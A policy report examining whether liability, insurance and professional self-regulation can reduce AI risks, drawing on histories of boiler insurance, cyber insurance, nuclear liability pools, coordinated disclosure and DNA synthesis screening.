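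Bessent said the companies were asking for an exemption in return for slowing down. Bracken describes a much narrower request from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards. This waiver would protect competitors from antitrust law when they discuss safety, but it would not stop a victim from suing one of them over a dangerous product. Bessent's concern had some basis, however, because OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that would limit liability for harms caused by AI.

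Bessent repeated the argument on CNBC the following week. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports him saying that AI companies must take responsibility for themselves and "can slow down any time they want to". The judgment-proof problem makes this doubtful for the worst risks. Pringle points out that only a handful of companies are likely to succeed in AI, and a company hoping to be one of them may not slow down to avoid an expected cost of $0.5 billion a year. Bessent also told the committee that he wanted more open-source models made in the US. The developers of such models would be among the hardest to hold liable for misuse.

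Refusing a liability shield also leaves existing law in place, under which causation and intent are hard to prove. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats chose company liability as one of their subjects for legislation after winning both houses of Congress in November's elections.

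A draft by Senate negotiators would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws. Negligence and product liability in the US are mostly state law, so if the final text also overrode ordinary negligence claims, the bill could leave victims with fewer ways to sue even though it creates a new duty.

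Congress could also shield from liability only those companies that meet certain safety standards. It took this approach to copyright in 1998, when it protected internet services that met conditions that included having a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. Cox lost that protection because it had not properly carried out such a policy, but after the 2026 ruling it no longer needed the protection. Sotomayor complained that the majority had made the protection obsolete. If courts rarely held AI companies liable even without a shield, the companies would likewise gain little by meeting its conditions.

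## Can insurers reduce AI risk, or only price it?

Companies that fear lawsuits usually buy insurance against them. This can weaken the incentive to be careful that liability creates, because a careless company no longer bears the whole loss. But an insurer that has to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them, and it can refuse to cover customers who won't take precautions.

### How insurance can prevent accidents

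An insurer can inspect a customer's premises, make cover conditional on a precaution such as sprinklers, or charge less to customers who install them. It also sees the claims of thousands of customers, so it can learn sooner than any one customer which precautions work.

Insurers need these tools because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a break-in that costs $2 million, and a $20,000 precaution would cut the chance to 2%. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $60,000 of expected loss a year.

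| Arrangement | What the company saves each year by taking the precaution | Is the precaution worth $20,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $60,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Company pays the first $500,000 of any loss | $15,000 | No |
| Full cover, with $50,000 off the premium for taking the precaution | $50,000 | Yes |

The discount works only if the insurer can check that the customer has really taken the precaution.

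Insurers also need losses to be largely independent. If 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million. If instead all the customers use the same software, and the 1% chance is of a fault that hits every one of them, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. To cover a bad year, it needs access to $10 billion rather than $130 million, nearly 80 times as much. Insurers can buy cover from reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, but this helps less if the reinsurers' other clients depend on the same software.

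Insurance works best when there are many similar losses, the insurer can observe precautions, and claims are limited in size and mostly unrelated.

### Boilers and electrical goods

Steam boilers met these conditions well. They exploded often enough in the nineteenth century for engineers to study the causes, and an explosion in one town rarely set off one in another. In April 1865 the boilers of the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded, killing more than 1,100 people. The following year, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspections and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and owners had to make repairs to keep their coverage. The company also published a journal that listed explosions and discussed their causes.

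Boiler explosions later became much rarer, but it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. Steel improved, and states began to regulate boilers. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. Owners who paid for inspections may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) made precautions easier to verify. William Merrill, an electrical inspector who had examined the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair for insurers, set up the laboratory in 1894 with their support. Manufacturers send products to UL, where engineers test them against published standards, and those that pass can carry UL's mark. Inspectors visit factories to check that the goods on sale match the ones that passed. An insurer or building inspector can look for the mark instead of repeating the test. Manufacturers now pay for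 this work, which gives UL a reason to please them, but the mark would be worth little if approved products kept catching fire.

Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that state and local governments usually turn model codes from such private bodies into law. Insurers then reward communities that enforce those codes.

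### What cyber insurers achieved

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, has a much weaker record. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to improve security. As CSIS summarises their study, insurers competed on price and how much they covered, asked customers shallow questions about their security, and were inconsistent in holding them to their answers. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

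The think tank RUSI had reached a similar conclusion about security practices in 2021. But two years later, its researchers found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay ransoms than uninsured ones, which casts some doubt on the claim that insurance contributes to ransomware.

Cyber insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware claims lost them money. The price of American cyber cover more than doubled in the year to late 2021, according to the broker Marsh. Many insurers began to refuse customers who didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. This suggests insurers can spread a simple precaution quickly once they know it matters and have the bargaining power to demand it.

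A computer network is harder to inspect than a boiler. Staff change the network every week, and the insurer often has to rely on the customer's answers to a questionnaire. Unlike corrosion, attackers also adapt, looking for whatever the questionnaire missed.

### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017 attackers hid malicious software in an update to an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used. The malware, later known as NotPetya, spread through company networks and made computers unusable. It reached the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, the food company Mondelez and many others within hours. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and the US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

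Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered "all risks" except those specifically excluded. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. Merck replied that the exclusion was about armed conflict and didn't apply to malware that had reached the company through its accounting software. A New Jersey court agreed in a decision published in January 2022, as did an appeals court in 2023. The parties settled in January 2024, a day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

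Merck won in the lower courts but went more than six years without a final answer. Insurers then changed their contracts. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had already told its members to state whether each policy covered cyber losses, and from March 2023 it also required separate cyber policies to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. These changes make cover clearer, but they can also remove it for the kind of attack that hits many companies at once.

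CSIS argues that cyber losses are easier to insure than AI losses because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But the NotPetya malware did spread across many companies, so the difference is only one of degree.

### Which AI losses can insurers cover?

The answer depends on whether the loss is an ordinary error by a deployed system or a catastrophe.

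| What insurance needs | Ordinary errors, such as a chatbot quoting a false price | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar losses | Increasingly, though models change quickly | No, and nobody should wait for them |
| Observable precautions | Partly, if the customer allows audits | Partly for hosted models; hardly at all for private use of open-weight ones |
| Limited claims | Usually | No |
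| Largely independent claims | Only if customers don't share the same fault | No |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three parts and had serious difficulty with five more. CSIS says two of the failures were the maximum possible loss and insurers' inability to see what customers do, but it gives the third as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another.

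CSIS illustrates how widely losses vary by comparing the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of pricing AI risk, because insurers could price chatbot mistakes and copyright claims separately, as they can with burst pipes and aircraft crashes.

Shared models are a more serious obstacle. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that approves an entire faulty production run, so one error leads to thousands of claims. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from the same cause. An insurer can limit this danger by covering customers that use different models, but earlier experiments suggest that different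 models share many of their mistakes.

Insurers also know little about how customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion because few insurers collected data. Restricted access to models makes this worse. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because they could not properly evaluate the most advanced models.

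### The retreat from AI cover

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation, while the other two apply only to particular kinds of claim (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

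More than 60 insurers had filed for AI exclusions by the time CSIS published its paper, and state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, someone suing a builder over a collapsed wall could jeopardize the builder's coverage just by alleging that AI was used in the design.

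CSIS overstates the evidence so far when it calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the US and says it is regulating by withdrawal. Filing for an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it, and AIG, which filed for one, said it had no current plans to do so. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers were still silent on AI in September, which leaves claims open to dispute. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI will be uninsurable are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market is likely to develop, as one did for hacking.

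The market for AI insurance is small. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed target. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer for problems such as false output, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million. AIUC's approach is close to the one that worked for boilers. Customers must meet its standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. No published claims record is long enough to show whether this prevents accidents.

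Other insurers are more selective. AXA XL's AI insurance covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Mosaic, another specialist, declines to cover language models and calls them "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Small businesses may therefore have the fewest options, even though they are the least able to inspect the models they use. Their contracts with AI developers give them little help. For example, OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

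A CSIS paper proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the paper. Connecticut plans to license up to five of these organisations in a pilot from July 2027. The proposal addresses a real problem, since insurers can't reward precautions they can't see, but verifiers would have a conflict of interest because their customers would be paying them. They would also have to retest a system whenever an update changed how it behaved, whereas a boiler changes little in the month after an inspection.

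The paper's other main proposal is a shared database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine failures anonymously in return for some legal protection, as pilots do with near misses. A law would require them to report the most serious failures. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory incident reporting, even though they doubt that insurers will make AI safer. The data would help engineers and regulators whether or not insurers used it well.

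### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, became public on 26 October. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI without adequate safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the filing also says that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

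Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors sue later. The warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about what insurance can cover, because it is consistent with what AI companies have been able to buy. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Insurance did not fully pay for that settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

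### Should AI companies have to buy insurance?

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Insurers would examine each company's safety before covering it, and a reckless company would pay more or be unable to operate. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, also thinks insurers can reduce harm from AI, though Trout works for AIUC, which would gain from a larger AI insurance market.

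Compulsory insurance makes sense for ordinary AI errors. Massachusetts required car owners to buy liability insurance in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. A similar rule for companies that use AI in medicine or lending would let victims claim from an insurer when a start-up can't pay damages. It would also stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones by going without insurance.

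For catastrophes, it is hard to set the required amount of cover. A $50 million policy would cover one thousandth of 1% of the $5 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. If the law required $50 billion of cover, no company could buy it today, so the rule would amount to a ban until insurers offered that much. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should decide on it openly instead of leaving it to insurers. Insurers also have no financial reason to care about harm above the policy limit, just as a judgment-proof company has none to care about harm it can't pay for.

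An insurance requirement is harder to enforce for open-weight models. A government could make a domestic developer buy insurance before publishing a model, but it could not force anonymous users to buy a policy, and a foreign developer could ignore the rule.

### The nuclear scheme

The US has dealt with limited insurance capacity before. In the 1950s private insurers would offer only $60 million of liability cover per nuclear plant, far less than a serious accident might cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government added up to $500 million and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the public money with a pool funded by the industry.

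Today the operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that cap, and Congress has promised only to decide what else to do for the victims. That is a vaguer commitment than CSIS suggests when it describes the federal government as standing behind both layers.

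The cap is why critics say the scheme subsidises nuclear power. If an accident cost $100 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear about $84 billion, and operators pay no premium for that protection. Estimates of its value differ by a factor of more than 30 because nobody has good data on the worst accidents. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office suggested about $600,000 in 2008. So the subsidy is real, but it may be small for nuclear power. It could be much larger for AI, where the worst case might be worse and its probability is even less certain.

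The shared pool is the better part of the scheme to copy, because it gives each operator a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. A July 2026 report by AIUC with insurers, AI companies and researchers outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If ten developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could lose $2 billion because of a rival's mistake. That would be enough to make them ask about each other's safety, although the pool would cover only about 0.4% of a $5 trillion catastrophe.

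CSIS objects that reactors are few, in known places and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This makes it hard to decide whether a model's failure is covered and who should pay for it. The handful of companies that train the most capable models are easier to find, so an insurance pool could start with them. It would still have to define in advance what triggers a payment, or victims might spend years in court, as Merck did.

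A purely public backstop is simpler but does less to encourage care. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks. FDD (2025), a national security think tank, proposes a separate programme for cyber losses and argues that the government could recover its costs from the industry afterwards. In comments to the Treasury, FDD (2026) adds that private reinsurers cannot remove the limits on cyber cover. The AIUC report warns that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence of moral hazard. For AI, a government could reduce both problems by charging for its protection and refusing it to developers that fail safety audits.

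The terrorism programme also requires insurers to report every year on what they cover and how much they could lose. An essay in AI Frontiers proposes measuring AI risk in a similar way. Regulators could ask insurers how many of their customers depend on the same few AI models and what would happen if one of those models failed. They could do this without first promising to pay for any losses.

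## When do technical communities succeed in policing themselves?

People can often tell whether others in their field are being careful, which an insurer often can't do. Some technical communities use this knowledge to enforce norms without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. Amateur radio operators, security researchers and biologists have all tried this, with very different results.

### Ostrom's conditions

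The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied why some communities had looked after a shared pasture, forest or irrigation canal for centuries while others had ruined theirs. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 stopped people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count cows, and the official who collected the fines kept half the money.

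In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that long-lasting communities tended to meet.

1. It is clear who belongs to the community and what they share.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's share of the costs matches their share of the benefits.
3. Most people who have to follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are members of the community or answer to its members.
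5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the community's right to make its own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups run their own affairs within bigger ones.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for these conditions. But the studies were about natural resources, where a villager who overgrazes the shared pasture also suffers the damage. A dangerous virus or a software flaw mostly harms outsiders, so members have less reason to prevent the harm. Starting with small penalties also makes sense only if the community can survive a first offence.

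| Community | Who is a member? | What can others monitor? | What is the sanction? | What stands behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur radio in the US | Anyone who passes an exam and gets a licence | Transmissions | A warning, a fine or the loss of the licence | The FCC |
| Security research | Anyone who looks for flaws | Whether companies fix flaws in time and researchers wait before publishing | Publicity for slow companies; lost trust and payments for hasty researchers | Customers and computer crime law |
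| iGEM, a student biology competition | Teams that enter | Project plans and safety forms | Disqualification | Universities and biosafety law |
| DIY biology | Anyone who takes part | Work in shared labs, but very little at home | Disapproval or exclusion from a lab | General law |
| DNA suppliers | Companies that agree to screen | Orders and customers | Lost business with careful buyers | Increasingly, conditions on US research funding |

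### Call signs and volunteer monitors

Amateur radio meets most of Ostrom's conditions. American operators have to pass an exam that covers the rules as well as the technology. Each licensed station has a unique call sign, which the operator must transmit at least every ten minutes and at the end of a conversation. The rules forbid codes that hide a message's meaning, so anyone in range can hear who is speaking and what they are saying. If someone refuses to give a call sign, other operators can locate the transmitter by taking bearings on the signal from several places. They have good reason to do this because one person's interference can make a shared frequency useless for everyone.

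In 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to accept volunteers' help in monitoring amateur radio. Under a 2019 agreement, the American Radio Relay League, the national association for amateur operators, trains volunteers who record violations, commend good operators and pass serious cases to the FCC. The FCC can warn offenders, fine them or take away their licences. In 2022 it proposed a $34,000 fine for an amateur who had transmitted on firefighters' frequencies during an Idaho wildfire. A fire official tracked him down, so the case shows that the FCC can punish offenders, but not that the volunteers can detect them.

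It is hard to know how much misconduct the volunteers prevent. Amateur radio is also an easy case for self-policing, because the rules ban most paid use and few operators could profit from breaking them. The most important precondition is that operators can hear one another, whereas people use AI in private. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home transmits nothing that others could monitor. Developers could give AI agents something like a call sign, but this would only identify agents whose owners were willing to use one.

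### Disclosure deadlines

If a security researcher publishes a flaw right away, it helps attackers, but if the researcher keeps quiet, the company may never fix it. Most researchers now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately, give the company a fixed time to repair it, and publish the details when the repair is out or the time is up.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If a company meets the 90-day deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the economic argument for such a deadline, which has to be long enough for the company to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

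Companies seem to respond to disclosure deadlines. They fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. These are Project Zero's own figures, and companies may treat a report from Google as more urgent than one from a stranger. Faster repairs also don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. Landolt and colleagues cite an older study by Eric Rescorla that found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software much better.

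This norm is now both commercial practice and law. Many companies pay researchers who report flaws and follow the rules. Since 2020, US federal agencies have had to publish instructions for reporting flaws in their systems. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. But a law can require reporting without keeping the norm's purpose of getting flaws fixed before attackers use them. Since 2021, China has made companies report flaws to its government within 48 hours, which led to fears that its spies would use them before anyone had a patch.

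### When a patch becomes an attack

Landolt and colleagues identify three conditions that disclosure deadlines need in order to work:

- Attackers do not already know about the flaw.
- The company can patch the flaw before someone else finds it.
- Users have time to install the patch before attackers work out how to exploit what it fixes.

The last condition matters because an attacker can compare the old software with the new and see what the company changed. In 2003 the Blaster worm appeared about four weeks after Microsoft's patch. Landolt and colleagues cite research showing that this interval has since shrunk from days or weeks to hours. They also argue that AI weakens the other two conditions, because people with similar models can find the same flaw independently and cheaply.

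Suppose that each day either 10% or 50% of the machines that still need a patch install it.

| Time from patch to attack | Machines still exposed if 10% update each day | Machines still exposed if 50% update each day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 5% | Almost none |
| 7 days | 48% | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 90% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 97% | 84% |

Faster updates help a great deal when attackers need a week to turn a patch into an attack, but much less when they need six hours. Changing the 90-day disclosure deadline would not solve this, because the danger begins when the patch comes out. A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix it before announcing the flaw, so it largely avoids the problem. A hospital has to test a patch on its equipment before installing it, and may be exposed for weeks.

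AI also speeds up repairs. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, according to Landolt and colleagues. But a volunteer project that receives ten AI-assisted reports a day, as curl did, may struggle to meet any deadline. Coordinated disclosure will probably remain useful for software with a well-staffed maintainer and automatic updates, but protect other software much less than it does now.

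### From Asilomar to community labs

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the meeting's recommendations into guidelines and made them a condition of its funding. Private companies did not have to comply, so in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed its own rules for every laboratory in the city.

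The scientists at Asilomar had several of the advantages that Ostrom found in groups that govern themselves well. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and the researchers who took the risks would have been among the first to fall ill. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The meeting is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree on precautions against accidents, but it provides little evidence about deliberate misuse.

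iGEM reaches biologists early in their careers. Student teams engineer organisms and present the results at an annual competition. They have to describe their safety precautions, ask permission to use organisms or genetic parts that are not on an approved list, and keep modified organisms inside the laboratory. A team that breaks the rules can be disqualified, which matters to students who have worked on a project for months. iGEM can enforce this because teams want something that only it can give them.

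DIY biologists, who work outside universities and companies, wrote codes of ethics at meetings in Europe and North America in 2011. The codes call for safety, openness and peaceful use. A community laboratory can refuse access to someone who ignores them, but that penalty doesn't affect people who have their own equipment at home. In 2017 the biohacker Josiah Zayner injected himself with gene-editing material in front of an audience. California later passed a law requiring sellers of gene-therapy kits, who are easier to find than people experimenting at home, to warn buyers not to use the kits on themselves.

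### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had formal training, university connections and colleagues who knew the norms, but he still created the first gene-edited babies. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. He was trying to make the children resistant to HIV, and announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018. The same week, a journal published ethical principles he had co-written for the technology.

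Some of the American scientists who knew of the plan objected, but none made it public. Ostrom's conditions help explain why. Nobody was responsible for monitoring this work across borders, and worried scientists had no obvious place to report it. The community also had no way to penalize He before the twins were born. Private disapproval did little to offset the fame he expected, and the Chinese rules he broke set no clear criminal penalty.

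A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. The harsh reaction may deter others, so the norm against implanting such embryos had some value. But it did not prevent the first violation, which a norm must do when one violation could be catastrophic.

### What DNA suppliers check

Companies that make synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous project whatever its organiser believes. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen customers and the sequences they order. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience, who thinks everyone in the field has "a vested interest" in legitimate use. Suppliers would suffer if someone used their products to start a pandemic.

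Each DNA supplier saves money by leaving screening to others. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, tested 38 suppliers and found that 36 would ship genetic material that screening should have caught. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that some governments are reluctant to regulate because doing so could put their own companies at a competitive disadvantage, and that free automated screening could make regulation easier to accept.

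AI has made screening harder. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, tested whether screening software could recognise harmful proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. The team generated about 76,000 designs for 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. *Made-to-order bioweapons?* reports that one tool missed more than 75% of the redesigned proteins.

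After the developers updated their DNA-screening software, it missed about 3% of AI-designed toxin variants, according to Science News. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives an average detection rate of 72% after the update, which would mean 28% got through. The two figures probably cover different sets of designs, since the study concentrated on variants that were more likely to keep their original function. The whole test took place on computers, so it did not show how many of the designs would have been harmful.

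The team handled the discovery much as a security researcher would handle a software flaw. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says that the team worked discreetly for ten months and distributed a patch to DNA suppliers around the world before publishing. Ten months is more than three times Project Zero's usual disclosure deadline. Secrecy was easier to keep because only a small group of specialists needed to know, and suppliers could update their software without waiting for millions of users.

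A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested four repaired tools on shorter stretches of DNA, which are harder to screen. Two were reliable down to 50 nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers concluded that the repaired tools work against widely used AI design software, but they expect screening based on similarity to known threats to become less effective as that software improves. Methods for predicting what a sequence does are not ready for use. Some of the researchers work for companies that make or use screening tools, which gave them the access they needed but is also a reason to want independent tests.

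### Screening becomes a condition of funding

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a policy with real penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

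It also covers new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. They must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One person's violation can count against a whole institution, so universities have a reason to watch their own staff.

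The requirement does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and the rules after Asilomar left the same gap. A supplier with both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend the requirement to all suppliers. Major American suppliers support a law for the whole market because it would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

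王 (2026) relays other objections in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that screening synthetic DNA leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part.

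The policy applies only to the US, though the UK, the EU and New Zealand are pursuing similar measures. The policy researcher Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their access to the US market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, in which more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Even if the industry met both targets, someone might still find a supplier that did not screen, so meeting them would be more likely to make misuse difficult than impossible.

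### Skill without an apprenticeship

Communities usually teach norms alongside skills. A biology student learns from a supervisor which experiments need special containment and which nobody should do. Radio operators have to learn the rules to pass the exam. During training, newcomers also make friends and build careers they could lose by behaving badly.

AI lets people gain some of these skills without joining the community, so they can get technical help without meeting a supervisor, learning the local rules or having a professional reputation to protect. This has gone furthest in software, where an outsider can use AI to find a flaw and publish it the same day. Biology still involves practical work that is hard to learn from text, so many newcomers will probably need help from other people.

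A developer can train its model to teach safety rules along with techniques, and some users will follow them. Others can ignore the rules or use an open-weight model that someone has altered to omit them. Attaching a rule to something people need is more reliable because it works whether or not they have learned the norm. A benchtop machine that blocks unauthorised jobs works equally well against a careless professor and a stranger who learned biology from a chatbot, provided neither can disable the check.

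### Restraint among a few AI developers

Norms may work better among the companies that build the most capable models, because these companies are few, can recognise one another, and need scarce chips and skilled staff. Their response to the weaknesses that AI found in cryptography is an early test. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the US government about their discoveries and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

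This resembles coordinated disclosure, but the usual conditions hardly apply. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. The flaws are also in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods, which takes much longer than installing a patch.

Monitoring is also weak. Outsiders cannot check who has access to the findings, and the joint statement sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did.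 The joint statement does not mention a pause.

If the sources are right, the state had a lot to do with the companies' restraint. The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and insist on seeing significant findings first. It is unclear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might be tempted to keep a weakness secret for its own use. It did this with the Windows flaw exploited by EternalBlue, an attack tool that later leaked and helped the NotPetya malware spread.

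The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust cryptography only because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. A pause in a few laboratories would not stop others from making the same discoveries, and it would leave defenders with less warning. Goldwasser has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

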